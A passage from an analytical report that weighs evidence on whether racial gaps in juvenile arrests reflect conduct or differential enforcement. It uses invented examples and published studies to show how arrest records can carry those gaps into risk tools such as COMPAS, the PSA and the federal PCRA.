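1. Does the gap in juvenile arrests come mainly from differences in conduct or from differential enforcement? The more it comes from enforcement, the less a juvenile record shows about the person who has it.
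2. Do juvenile records help predict new arrests, and can they carry a racial disparity into a tool that never uses race? A record might predict arrests well simply because police treat the same people the same way twice.
3. How much do juvenile records change actual sentences and release decisions? An extra point may do nothing if the score stays in the same band or the judge ignores it.
4. What would happen if a tool dropped these records, counted fewer of them or corrected for unequal enforcement? The answer depends on how much accuracy the tool would lose, how far the disparity would shrink and what judges would rely on instead.

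## Does the arrest gap reflect conduct or enforcement?

A group's arrest rate depends on how often its members break the law and how often their offences lead to arrest. The national Black-white arrest ratio of 3.0 could mean that Black youth commit three times as many offences per person, that police are three times as likely to arrest them for the same offence, or that smaller differences in both multiply to three.

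Most offences never lead to an arrest, so a small difference in enforcement can produce a large gap in arrests. *The Great Decoupling* (Weaver, Papachristos and Zanger-Tishler, 2019) cites an estimate by the criminologist Delbert Elliott that only about 2 percent of the serious violent offences people admit in surveys end in arrest. If the chance of arrest for each offence were 2 percent for white teenagers and 4 percent for Black teenagers, Black teenagers would have twice as many arrests for the same conduct.

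Nobody has a full count of offences to set against the arrests. Researchers use three substitutes:

| Method | What researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Offences that young people admit in surveys, and their arrests | People forget or hide offences, and one group may hide more than another |
| Victims' descriptions | The race of offenders as victims describe them, and the race of the people police arrest | Covers only crimes in which the victim saw the offender, and victims can misjudge age and race |
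| Decisions after police contact | How officers treat youths they have stopped or arrested for similar offences | Leaves out whom the police stop in the first place |

### What young people say they have done

Among 17-year-olds in the National Youth Survey, 36 percent of Black males and 25 percent of white males said they had committed a serious violent offence (robbery, rape, or aggravated assault involving an injury or a weapon) in the past year. The figures for females were 18 and 10 percent. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *Juvenile Crime, Juvenile Justice* (2001) puts the overall Black-white ratio at 1.5 in self-reports and 4 in arrests, so conduct did differ, but by much less than arrests.

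That comparison may exaggerate the role of enforcement. The survey figures count people who committed at least one serious violent offence, while arrest rates usually count every arrest. If Black offenders committed more of these offences on average, the ratio of offences would be higher than 1.5.

People may also lie about their offending, and no record of actual offending exists, so researchers can check only whether people admit to their arrests. In the research Weaver and colleagues reviewed, people usually reported about 80 percent of the arrests on file, but results varied. In one Chicago sample, 45.5 percent of youths with an official arrest did not report it, and 23.4 percent of those without one said they had been arrested.

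Some researchers found that Black respondents left out more offences and arrests than white respondents, while others found no difference. Elliott objected that the older findings relied on local arrest records that overstated arrests of Black people. If a record wrongly lists an arrest, a respondent who truthfully denies it appears to be hiding it.

Weaver and colleagues used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth to compare two generations of young adults, 5,837 people interviewed in 1980 and 8,683 interviewed in 2002. They scored each person on how often he or she had committed six kinds of offence in the past year, including theft, assault and selling drugs. They then estimated the chance that a person with a given score had ever been arrested.

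In the 1980 interviews, Black and white people with the same score for self-reported crime had almost the same chance of arrest. In 2002, the chance was about 20 percent for both races among people who reported little or no crime, but at a score of 3 it was about 80 percent for Black people and 60 percent for white people. The people interviewed in 2002 were teenagers in the late 1990s, as was the 46-year-old arrested at 15.

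The three researchers' evidence doesn't quite support their conclusion that a substantial share of the younger generation "experienced arrest without committing a crime". They counted arrests at any age but offences only from the past year, so someone who was arrested for stealing at 16 and had stopped stealing by 20 would count as arrested without offending. They got similar results when they counted only the past year's arrests, which partly answers this objection.

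The survey questions also changed. In 1980, interviewers asked everyone about shoplifting, burglary and car theft separately. Later interviewers asked about some of these only if the person had already admitted to stealing. The share of people who admitted any offence other than drug use fell from 52 to 15 percent, and the new questions may explain part of that drop. The comparison between Black and white people in 2002 is more reliable because both groups answered the same questions.

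*Perpetuating Disadvantage*, a dissertation based on the later survey, found only mixed evidence of racial disadvantage in arrest, conviction and incarceration among people who reported the same level of delinquency. Where a disparity did appear, individual risk factors and socioeconomic status accounted for much of it. Black teenagers might therefore have more arrests partly because police arrest poor teenagers more readily and Black teenagers are more likely to be poor.

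Researchers in Pittsburgh asked boys, their mothers and their teachers about the boys' violence, so the results depended less on the boys' honesty. Poverty, family circumstances, neighbourhood and other risk factors explained most of the racial difference in reported violence. They did not explain the difference in court petitions for violence, where the Black-white ratio was 21 to 1. Petitions depend on intake officers' decisions as well as police decisions, so the ratio reflects more than arrests, but a difference in conduct alone seems unlikely to produce it.

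### The same number of arrests, but fewer offences

People who use a risk tool infer conduct from arrests. *Racial Bias in Criminal Records* (Grunwald, 2024) tested whether a given number of arrests reflects the same amount of offending for each race. It used data from Pathways to Desistance, a study of 1,354 serious young offenders that collected both their arrest records and their own accounts of their crimes.

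Black subjects had committed fewer offences of each of the four types than white subjects with the same number of arrests. The last column of the table converts each result into a rough ratio of arrests per offence. For property crime, 47 offences by Black subjects led to as many arrests as 100 by white subjects, so Black subjects had about 2.1 times as many arrests per offence (100/47).

| Type of offence | Black subjects' offences, compared with white subjects who had equal arrests | Black offences per 100 white offences | Approximate Black-white ratio of arrests per offence |
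|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 53% fewer | 47 | 2.1 |
| Violent | 30% fewer | 70 | 1.4 |
| Drug | 23% fewer | 77 | 1.3 |
| Drink-driving | 56% fewer | 44 | 2.3 |

Hispanic subjects had committed 19 percent fewer drug offences and 46 percent fewer drink-driving offences than white subjects with the same number of arrests.

Grunwald's ratios in the last column measure how far arrest records mislead about conduct. They don't directly measure police bias, because records can mislead without any officer acting unfairly. Arrests are partly a matter of luck, so a person with two arrests may have committed three offences or thirty. If Black subjects offended less on average, those with two arrests would probably have committed fewer offences than white subjects with two arrests, even if police treated every offence alike.

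The same pattern could appear if Black teenagers admitted to a smaller share of their offences than white teenagers did. Suppose a Black teenager and a white teenager each have two arrests and have each stolen ten times, but the Black teenager admits to only five thefts. He would appear to have committed half as many thefts as the white teenager, with the same number of arrests. Grunwald developed a test for unequal reporting and found relatively little sign that it had exaggerated the results, except possibly for drug trafficking. Unequal reporting could explain the whole property result only if Black subjects hid more than half of the offences they would have admitted had they been as candid as white subjects.

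Other researchers compared the Pathways subjects' official arrests with the arrests they reported over seven years. The two sources agreed moderately well, and to about the same degree for each race. This is some evidence that subjects of different races were similarly honest, though a person may admit an arrest that is on file and still hide a theft that nobody knows about.

The same researchers found no racial difference in the share of subjects who had an official arrest. This finding and Grunwald's can both be true despite the apparent conflict. If Black subjects committed fewer offences but police were more likely to arrest them for each one, similar shares of both groups could be arrested. The share with any arrest is also a crude measure because it counts a person with one arrest the same as a person with ten.

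All of the Pathways subjects were serious offenders, so the percentages may not apply to people like the 22-year-old, whose only juvenile arrest followed a fight.

### How victims describe offenders

The National Crime Victimization Survey asks people about crimes against them and what the offender looked like, so its data don't depend on what offenders admit or whom police arrest. For the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine, Greenfeld compared these descriptions with arrests for 1993 to 1997, counting offenders the victim thought were under 18.

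| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery, victims' descriptions | 58% | 27% | 12% |
| Robbery, arrests | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Aggravated assault, victims' descriptions | 31% | 51% | 15% |
| Aggravated assault, arrests | 41% | 57% | 2% |

The Black share of robbery arrests was almost the same as the Black share of offenders described by robbery victims. Victims described about 2.1 Black offenders for every white one, and police arrested 1.6 Black juveniles for every white one. These figures do not suggest that police arrested Black juveniles more readily than white juveniles.

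For aggravated assault, the Black share was ten percentage points higher in arrests than in victims' descriptions. This difference could reflect unequal enforcement or the way police classified race. Victims put 15 percent of offenders in the "other" category, while police put only 2 percent there. If police recorded most of the young people whom victims described as "other" as Black, classification could explain the whole difference.

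Greenfeld also used 1994 court data from 15 states to follow assault cases through the justice system. For every 100 Black juveniles who committed an aggravated assault, 52 were reported to the police and 22 reached juvenile court. For every 100 white juveniles who did so, 39 were reported and 15 reached court. About 42 percent of the reported Black offenders and 38 percent of the reported white offenders reached court. Most of the difference arose earlier, when victims or witnesses decided whether to call the police.

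Unequal enforcement can therefore begin before an officer arrives. People may call the police more readily about a Black teenager, or the assaults reported to them may have been more serious. These comparisons date from when juvenile arrests were near their peak, and leave out burglary, vandalism, drug crimes and most other offences in which no victim faces the offender.

### What police do after an arrest

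In *Racial Disparities in the Acquisition of Juvenile Arrest Records*, Raphael and Rozo (2019) studied whether California police booked the juveniles they arrested, because an arrest without a booking often doesn't enter the criminal history record.

Raphael and Rozo's 2016 draft covers about 1.27 million arrests of Black, white and Hispanic youths from 2001 to 2012. In those arrests, police booked 50 percent of the Black youths, 39 percent of the Hispanic youths and 33 percent of the white youths, a Black-white gap of 16.8 percentage points.

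About half of that gap disappeared when the researchers compared youths with the same current offence and similar arrest histories. Also accounting for the arresting agency reduced it to about 4 points, roughly a quarter of the original gap. The Hispanic-white gap fell from about 6 points to 1.6, almost entirely because of differences between agencies.

The unexplained quarter may differ from the share due to unequal enforcement. It could be too high if Black youths' offences were more serious in ways the charge doesn't show. Because the researchers compared people with the same charge, it could also be too low if officers chose heavier charges for Black youths.

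Adjusting for the agency also removes differences between cities from the estimated racial gap, although those differences still affect who gets a record. Police in cities with large Black and Hispanic populations booked young people of every race more often. A Black teenager in such a city might therefore get a record for an offence that would bring a white teenager elsewhere only a citation, even if each city's police treated both races alike.

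Raphael and Rozo also tested whether racial gaps were larger where officers had more discretion. Police book most arrestees once they turn 18. At 18, the booking rate for felony drug arrests rose by nearly 30 percentage points for white suspects but about half as much for Black suspects, so most of the racial gap closed almost at once. People's conduct doesn't change that suddenly, which suggests that officers had been using their discretion in favour of white youths.

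The gap was also largest for offences that led to booking about half the time. But both patterns are partly unavoidable, because the racial gap can't be large when police book nearly everyone or nearly no one. The draft's abstract says that disparities were largest in departments with the most discretion, but the published abstract mentions only age ranges and offences.

Being booked once makes a person more likely to be booked again. The draft compares people first arrested just before their 18th birthday with people first arrested just after it. The two groups were otherwise similar, but police booked the older group much more often. An earlier booking raised the chance of being booked at the second arrest by about 11 percentage points. One likely reason is that officers can look up criminal histories in their patrol cars. The published version also reports that a prior booking raises the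 chance of a later arrest.

By 18, an estimated 34 percent of Black Californians born from 1990 to 1993 had a booked arrest, compared with 8 percent of white Californians. If police had booked Black youths at the white rate after each arrest, the Black share would have been 24 percent and the gap would have shrunk from 26 points to 16. Raphael and Rozo's draft describes this reduction inconsistently, as half the gap in the introduction and at most 42 percent in the conclusion. The draft's abstract gives a range of 8 to 20 percent, but this is for smaller changes that leave in place the booking differences due to offence severity, or to both severity and agency. The published abstract gives no figure.

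### Whom police stop

Even with equal booking, most of the gap in California records would remain, because an estimated 62 percent of Black Californians in those birth years had at least one juvenile arrest, compared with 20 percent of white Californians. These shares may be too high, since a misspelled name can make one person look like two, but such errors would not create a threefold difference.

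Evidence from police encounters is older and less consistent. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine reviewed studies in which observers watched officers at work. Some researchers found that race affected how officers treated suspects. Others attributed racial differences in treatment to the suspect's manner or to complainants who wanted an arrest. The two most widely cited analyses of encounters with juveniles used observations from 1966 and 1970.

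Curfew enforcement can depend heavily on an officer's choice. In June 2024, Chicago police stopped a 15-year-old named Gregory just after midnight as he walked to a gas station near his home for snacks. He was out past the city's 10 p.m. curfew. By his account, they asked if he had anything on him, and he lifted his shirt. They then drove him home and let him go with a warning.

*Chicago police issue most curfew violations to Black and Latino teens*, published by the Investigative Project on Race and Equity in November 2026, found that officers filed more than 3,600 curfew reports from 2020 to September 2026. Nearly two thirds involved Black youths, who made up almost a third of the city's minors in 2024. About a quarter involved Hispanic youths, and less than a tenth involved white youths. More than a third of the reports came from four police districts.

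A curfew report doesn't necessarily mean an officer made an arrest or issued a citation, and nobody knows how many teenagers of each race were out after 10 p.m. The figures therefore can't show that police enforced the curfew unequally. But officers find curfew violations mainly where they patrol, and each stop gives them a chance to find something more serious. If Gregory had been carrying drugs, the walk might have ended in an arrest.

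Police in a wealthy suburb may handle teenagers very differently. In Amherst, a mostly white suburb of Buffalo, New York, Simon Singer found that as many as 64 percent of the young people studied had done something police could have arrested them for. Weaver and colleagues report that police had picked up only 22 percent and courts adjudicated about a tenth of those cases.

### Why conditions and enforcement can both matter

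Differences in conduct have causes too. In 1989, 40 percent of Black children and 12 percent of white children lived in poverty, and Black children were much more likely to live in high-poverty neighbourhoods. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) reports strong evidence of large racial differences in serious offending and police contact, and explains that both are concentrated in highly segregated, low-income neighbourhoods.

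*The Social Foundations of Racial Inequalities in Arrest Over the Life Course* (Sampson and Neil, 2024) tracked the arrests of nearly 1,000 people from Chicago between the ages of 10 and 40. At the peak ages, there were about 195 arrests per 1,000 Black people and 73 per 1,000 white people, according to *How Early-Life Conditions Shape Racial Disparities in Arrests*, Society Today's summary of the study. The study also estimated what the gap would have been if Black children had grown up in the same conditions as white children, including neighbourhood poverty, family structure and parents' income and education. The estimated gap almost disappeared, falling to about 10 arrests per 1,000 people at some ages.

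This suggests that childhood conditions account for most of the gap in Chicago, but it doesn't show that differences in conduct explain it. A poor neighbourhood can make a boy more likely to steal and also expose him to more police. Sampson and Neil did not separate these effects. They also did not estimate how often police would arrest white people who had grown up in extreme disadvantage.

Early conditions may explain less elsewhere. The economists Jordan, Karger and Neal found that their measures of early conditions predicted at least half of Black-white disparities in criminal justice involvement. They also found that schools that were especially good at getting eighth-graders into high school on time significantly reduced Black males' involvement with the criminal justice system.

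It can be misleading to ask what percentage of the gap comes from conduct. Suppose 1,000 white teenagers commit 1,000 offences, and police make an arrest for 2 percent of those offences. Another 1,000 Black teenagers, more of whom grew up poor, commit 1,500 offences, and police make an arrest for 4 percent.

| | Arrests of white teenagers | Arrests of Black teenagers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct and enforcement both differ | 20 | 60 | 3.0 |
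| Same enforcement, different conduct | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Same conduct, different enforcement | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |

The gap is 40 arrests. Equal enforcement would remove 30 of them (75 percent), and equal conduct would remove 20 (50 percent). The percentages add up to more than 100 because some arrests happen only when both differences exist. It would therefore be accurate to say both that enforcement accounts for most of the gap and that equal conduct would halve it.

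Conduct and enforcement can also affect each other over time. A booking at 15 makes a later booking more likely. Weaver and colleagues describe a study of adolescent boys in which police stops led to more offending later. Boys in the study who had reported little or no delinquency were as likely to be stopped as those who had reported more. For this reason, the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine called the choice between behaviour and bias a "false dichotomy".

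### The answer depends on the offence

Differences in conduct probably explain most of the gap for the most serious violence. The National Academies report that homicide is the leading cause of death among young Black men, and a count of deaths doesn't depend on whom the police arrest. Victims' descriptions of robbers also closely match the racial makeup of robbery arrests. Self-reports and Grunwald's estimate for violent crime suggest that enforcement matters more, but both depend on offenders' honesty, and "violent" covers a wider range of acts than the most serious violence. For aggravated assault, conduct and enforcement both seem to matter, and part of the difference comes from who calls the police.

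The arrest gap for property crime is harder to explain because victims seldom see the thief. Grunwald's estimate suggests a large difference in enforcement, but it comes from one sample of serious offenders. In California, Black youths arrested for property felonies were about 5 percentage points more likely to be booked, even after all the adjustments. Property offences also have a higher Black-white ratio of court referrals than offences against a person, so better evidence on property offences would help more than further work on robbery.

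The case for unequal enforcement is stronger for drugs. In a national sample that Weaver and colleagues cite, Black and Latino respondents were much less likely than white respondents to have committed drug offences but more likely to report an arrest for selling drugs. In Seattle, the police focus on crack cocaine and outdoor markets helped explain why Black people made up so many drug arrests. But drug offences are a small share of juvenile arrests and have a low referral ratio, so they explain little of the current gap.

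Most juvenile arrests are for other offences, such as simple assault and vandalism. Researchers know least about conduct for these offences, and officers often have the most freedom to let someone go. In California, the racial gap in booking was fairly small for misdemeanors, so any unequal treatment probably happens mostly when police decide whom to stop or arrest. The 22-year-old's fight in the park, for example, became an arrest because the police learned of it and an officer decided a warning was not enough.

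## Can a neutral input carry a racial disparity?

If police act on the same juvenile conduct more often in one racial group than in another, a larger share of that group will have points as adults on a risk tool that counts juvenile records, even if the tool doesn't use race. This is easiest to see in a hypothetical population where we specify how people behave.

### The same conduct, different records

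Groups A and B each have 1,000 young people, and 200 in each group commit an offence before 18. Police record 30 percent of the offenders in A and 15 percent of those in B, so 60 people in A and 30 in B have a juvenile record. Every record is accurate. As adults, half of the 200 offenders in each group and 10 percent of the other 800 commit a crime. Each group therefore has 180 adult offenders (100 plus 80) and 820 people who commit no crime as adults.

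A simple tool adds one point for a juvenile record and rates anyone with a point as high risk. It has no item for race.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a juvenile record, all rated high risk | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, people who offend as adults | 30 | 15 |
| Of these, people who do not | 30 | 15 |
| Everyone who does not offend as an adult | 820 | 820 |
| False positive rate | 30/820 = 3.7% | 15/820 = 1.8% |

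Among people who commit no crime as adults, those in group A are twice as likely to have a high rating as those in group B. The two groups behaved identically, so the whole difference comes from the police.

The tool's designers would have good reason to keep the item, because 45 of the 90 people with a record offend as adults (50 percent), compared with 315 of the other 1,910 (16 percent). People rated high have a 50 percent chance of committing an adult crime in both groups, so an agency that checked only whether high ratings were equally reliable would find no problem.

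Someone who favours counting juvenile records could argue that all 30 of A's false positives did offend as teenagers, and that the mistake lies in B, where 170 youthful offenders have no record, compared with 140 in A. The tool also misses 165 of B's 180 adult offenders but only 150 of A's, so victims in B have a complaint too. All this is true, and police could close the gap by recording more of B's offenders. Until they do, a man in A who offended as a teenager is more likely to get a point on his risk score than a man in B with the same past.

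### The arithmetic of false positives

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into high and low risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate.
- p is the prevalence, the share of the group that has the outcome.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people rated high risk who have the outcome.
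- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the tool rated low risk.

The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the tool rates (1 − FNR) × pN of them high risk. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each of these true positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

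The invented groups fit:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| p | 180/1,000 = 0.18 | 180/1,000 = 0.18 |
| PPV | 30/60 = 0.50 | 15/30 = 0.50 |
| FNR | 150/180 = 0.833 | 165/180 = 0.917 |
| FPR | 0.22 × 1 × 0.167 = 0.037 | 0.22 × 1 × 0.083 = 0.018 |

Only the false negative rate on the right side of the equation differs between the groups. Police recorded twice as many of A's young offenders, so the tool flags twice as many people in A who will offend again and twice as many who won't.

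Chouldechova used the identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica had reported that Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races, a property called predictive parity. Both statements were correct. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so p/(1 − p) was 1.04 and 0.64 respectively. With equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. When prevalence differs between groups, a tool with predictive parity can't also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for both.

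Predictive parity resembles calibration, but a tool can have either one without the other. Predictive parity compares the groups' offending rates among everyone above the cut-off, while calibration compares them at each score. The invented tool has predictive parity but narrowly fails calibration, because 16.0 percent of people without a record in A offend as adults, compared with 17.0 percent in B. The rate is lower in A because police miss fewer offenders there.

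COMPAS and the invented tool both have a gap in false positive rates, but for different reasons. In Broward County, the measured reoffending rates differed, and the identity made some gap unavoidable. In the invented population, the true rates are equal, and unequal policing alone creates the gap. Someone who knew only the false positive rates could not tell which reason applied.

The effect of a gap depends on what a high rating leads to. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which a high rating brings the maximum penalty and a low rating the minimum. If the two penalties differ by 12 months, people who will not offend as adults serve an average of 0.44 extra months in A and 0.22 in B. If a high rating brings help instead of punishment, the same gap means that A gets more of the help.

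### When the outcome is also an arrest

So far the invented tool's predictions have been tested against true adult crime, an advantage that real tools lack. Agencies normally test their tools against new arrests. Suppose police detect 60 percent of A's adult offenders and 30 percent of B's. Of the 60 people with a record in A, 30 offend and police arrest 18, a rearrest rate of 30 percent. Of the 30 people with a record in B, 15 offend and police arrest an average of 4.5, a rearrest rate of 15 percent.

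A researcher with only arrest data would conclude that a juvenile record is twice as bad a sign in A as in B, even though true reoffending is still 50 percent in both. People without a record also look riskier in A, where their arrest rate is 9.6 percent, compared with 5.1 percent in B. The researcher might therefore report that the tool is too lenient on A. If an agency raised A's scores in response, it would widen a gap that was already unfair.

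The overall arrest rates, 10.8 percent in A and 5.4 percent in B, would seem to confirm this, even though policing produced the difference in prevalence here. The researcher could explain the gap in false positive rates as an unavoidable result of different prevalence, as in Broward County.

Both the input and the outcome can contain error. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) covers both kinds, and warns that many tools still try to predict arrests or convictions for any new crime, including drug crimes, which may bias their estimates. The table varies the two errors separately. In the last row, police in A also arrest 30 teenagers who did nothing.

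| Police behaviour | People with a record, A and B | True reoffending among them | Rearrest among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal for juveniles, equal for adults (40% detected) | 60 and 30 | 50% and 50% | 20% and 20% |
| Equal for juveniles (20% recorded), unequal for adults | 40 and 40 | 50% and 50% | 30% and 15% |
| Unequal for both | 60 and 30 | 50% and 50% | 30% and 15% |
| Unequal for both, with 30 mistaken juvenile arrests in A | 90 and 30 | 37% and 50% | 22% and 15% |

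In the first row, the item passes a test of rearrest rates perfectly, although twice as many people in A have points for the same conduct. The test compares only people who already have records, so it cannot be used to judge who should have had one. In the last row, a record predicts adult crime less well in A than in B, but heavier policing of adults in A makes it appear to predict better.

Unequal treatment by officials can lower the risk ratings of the group they treat more harshly. In *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020), the economists Rambachan and Roth studied data that exist only when an official acts, such as the results of police searches. Suppose officers search 200 people in A on slight suspicion and find stolen goods on 20, while in B they search only the 50 most suspicious people and find goods on 10. The success rate is 10 percent in A and 20 percent in B. A tool trained on those searches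 would rate people in A as less risky, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal.

The choice of outcome can undo the reversal. If designers count finds per group member instead of per search, and each group has 1,000 members, the rates are 2 percent in A and 1 percent in B, and the tool's scores reflect the unequal policing. Rearrest usually works like finds per member, because a released defendant who steals without being caught stays in the data as a success. Bail data can also work like finds per search. If judges release only the safest defendants in A but release riskier ones in B, the released defendants from A will have fewer new arrests. A tool built on their records may then understate A's risk, while heavy policing of A can raise the same tool's estimate.

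### How large the effect might be in real tools

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the problem in tools that officials use. They drew samples of 10,000 people from Harris County, Texas, court records for 1992 to 2012 and scored them on four scales: the PSA's scales for a new arrest and a new violent arrest, Virginia's pretrial tool, and OGRS3, a British tool that predicts reconviction.

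The researchers first compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The Black people's scores were slightly higher on all four scales. But if police are more likely to arrest Black people for a given offence, Black people will on average have committed fewer offences than white people with the same number of arrests. They therefore estimated the offences that had not led to arrest and matched people again on total crime.

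The resulting data are "semi-synthetic": the people and their arrests are real, and the added offences are simulated. The researchers built them in four steps:

1. They estimated how often an offence leads to arrest, by race, sex and age. For drug offences and drink-driving, they used a national survey that asks people about their own conduct and arrests. For violent and property crime, they used victims' reports.
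2. They divided each group's arrests by its arrest rate to estimate its total offences.
3. They subtracted the arrests to find the number of offences that police had missed. In the main results, they assigned all of these to people in the court data, not to people without a record.
4. They distributed the missed offences at random within each group, with more going to people who already had an arrest for the same kind of offence.

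For example, suppose a certain offence leads to arrest 10 percent of the time when a Black man commits it and 5 percent of the time when a white man does. On average, a Black man with two arrests would have committed 18 other offences that did not lead to arrest, and a white man with one arrest would have committed 19. Both have a total of 20 offences, so the researchers would match them. But the Black man may well have a higher score because he has one more arrest.

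The table gives the average amount by which Black people's scores exceeded white people's, as a percentage of each scale's range.

| Scale | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated crime |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Zilka and colleagues summarise these as gaps of 0.5 to 2.8 points and 4.5 to 11.0 points. On the PSA's scale from 1 to 6, a gap of 1.1 percent is 0.06 of a point, which hardly matters. A gap of 7.1 percent is 0.36 of a point, equivalent to about one in three Black people scoring a full point higher than white people with the same estimated conduct.

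The direction of this result was almost certain, because the simulation assigns white people more missed offences per arrest, and matching on total crime then pairs them with Black people who have more arrests. The study adds an estimate of the gap's size, which depends on the arrest rates in the first step. When Zilka and colleagues multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by five, the gap on the PSA's new-arrest scale doubled to 14.2 percent.

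Changing the assumed share of missed crime committed by people with records, or the assumed strength of the link between missed offences and past arrests, affected the estimate less than changing the tool did. The gap was smaller on the violent-arrest scale, probably because drug offences and drink-driving, where arrest rates differ most, count for less on that scale. The gap was also larger for men than for women.

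For Hispanic people, matching on estimated crime changed each gap by less than half a percent of the scale's range, leaving all four below 1 percent. This result may be weak evidence about policing. The victims' survey had too few Hispanic offenders to estimate their arrest rates, so the researchers used the rates for white offenders, and the results varied widely when they changed their assumptions.

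The arrest rates are also national, while the records come from one county. Both surveys depend on people's honesty or memory. The simulation gives a plausible size for the effect but does not measure any particular person's conduct.

These findings do not concern juvenile records, since everyone in the samples was over 18 and the PSA excludes juvenile history. The PSA's gap therefore shows that differential enforcement can affect a tool through adult records alone.

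### The dispute over a federal tool

In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) make the strongest case that risk tools are not racially biased. They studied the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people and what services to offer. It has 15 items worth up to 18 points, nine of them for criminal history. The researchers paired each Black person with a white person of the same age, sex and offence type, for a sample of more than 33,000.

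After matching, Black people scored an average of 7.4 points and white people 6.2. Criminal history accounted for 66 percent of the difference, or about three quarters of a point, and employment and education for 28 percent. Without matching, the difference was 1.9 points, and criminal history accounted for 73 percent of it. The criminal history section covers the number of earlier arrests, past violence, broken supervision rules and similar facts. None of its items separates juvenile arrests from adult ones.

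Skeem and Lowenkamp nevertheless found little evidence of bias. Their reasoning was as follows:

1. A difference in average scores is not bias in itself, because poverty and other inequalities can produce real differences in risk. A test is biased if the same score means different things for different groups.
2. The same score meant nearly the same thing for both races. Among people rated moderate risk, for example, police later arrested 16 percent of the Black group and 14 percent of the white group for a violent offence.
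3. Arrests for violence are a fair outcome to test against, because officers have less discretion over them than over drug arrests, and victims' descriptions of offenders broadly match the arrest figures.
4. Criminal history is not a proxy for race. It would be one if race were the better predictor and criminal history merely stood in for it. In fact, criminal history had a correlation of 0.21 with violent arrest and race had one of 0.05. Skeem and Lowenkamp therefore called criminal history a mediator, a link in the chain between race and later arrest.

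They also answered the charge that biased records merely predict biased arrests. They found that items on work, friends, drugs and attitudes improved predictions even after controlling for criminal history. Similar tools also predict the crimes that people admit to in surveys. If risk scores reflected only police attention, they should not predict crimes that police never heard about.

This is good evidence that criminal records contain real information about conduct. It also counts against the view that Black defendants' records are heavily inflated. Grunwald found that Black subjects had committed fewer offences than white subjects with the same number of arrests. If that held for the federal sample and nothing else differed, Black people should have had fewer arrests for violent offences than white people with the same score, but they had slightly more. Both findings could be true if Black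 people also face risks that the score leaves out, such as dangerous neighbourhoods, or if unequal enforcement extends to arrests for violent offences.

The third step matters a great deal here. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined it directly by comparing the chances of arrest for Black and white violent offenders, and found a mismatch between rearrest and reoffending. The case for trusting violent arrests is strongest for robbery, where victims' descriptions closely match the arrests, and weaker for aggravated assault. Even if the outcome is fair, the tool's inputs still include earlier arrests for offences over which officers have more discretion.

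The second and fourth steps do not rule out unequal enforcement either. In the first row of the table on police behaviour, the juvenile record predicts equally well in both groups even though police created the whole difference in who has one. When police treat the two groups unequally, both as juveniles and as adults, rearrest has a correlation of 0.13 with the invented record and 0.10 with group membership. By Skeem and Lowenkamp's standard, the record is not a proxy for group, even though the groups' conduct was identical. Their test can show that a record adds information beyond race, but not why one race has more records.

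In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) replied briefly that criminal history does affect the relationship between race and future arrest. This is not a valid objection, because Skeem and Lowenkamp meant the same thing when they called criminal history a mediator. The reply also presents the 66 percent figure as evidence that bias is unlikely. In Skeem and Lowenkamp's paper, that figure only describes where the gap in scores comes from, and the main evidence against bias is that people with equal scores had similar arrest rates regardless of race.

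The two critics' stronger argument is that COMPAS may be unbiased as a measure of rearrest and still be biased as a measure of reoffending. This happens in the invented example if the designers fit the tool to arrests. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) likewise calls rearrest a debatable stand-in for crime.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also estimated the bias in ProPublica's data at 12 to 19 percent after accounting for other differences between Black and non-Black defendants. But they describe this figure in one place as a gap in risk scores and in another as a gap in recidivism rates. A gap in scores between otherwise similar people might come from the tool, while a gap in recidivism might come from conduct, policing or both.

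They then trained a standard statistical model on the data as a substitute for COMPAS, whose formula is secret. The model widened the disparity. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as white people to count as high risk in the original data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. Some widening can happen whenever a tool turns probabilities into two categories. If everyone in one group had a 51 percent risk and everyone in the other had a 49 percent risk, a cut-off at 50 percent would rate all of the first group high risk and none of the second.

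The article goes too far in claiming that no evidence supports the presumption that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. The homicide figures and victims' descriptions of robbers do support that presumption, at least for the most serious violence. The argument about outcomes still holds if enforcement accounts for only part of the difference in arrests.

### Tests on defendants in Indiana

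Indiana's pretrial tool, the IRAS-PAT, produced almost the opposite pattern to the federal one. Lowder, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in the Predictive Accuracy of IRAS-PAT Assessments*, followed 1,408 Black and 5,511 white defendants in 12 counties from their release until their cases ended. Average scores on the 9-point scale were nearly identical, 3.52 for Black and 3.48 for white defendants, but the scores predicted arrests less well for Black defendants.

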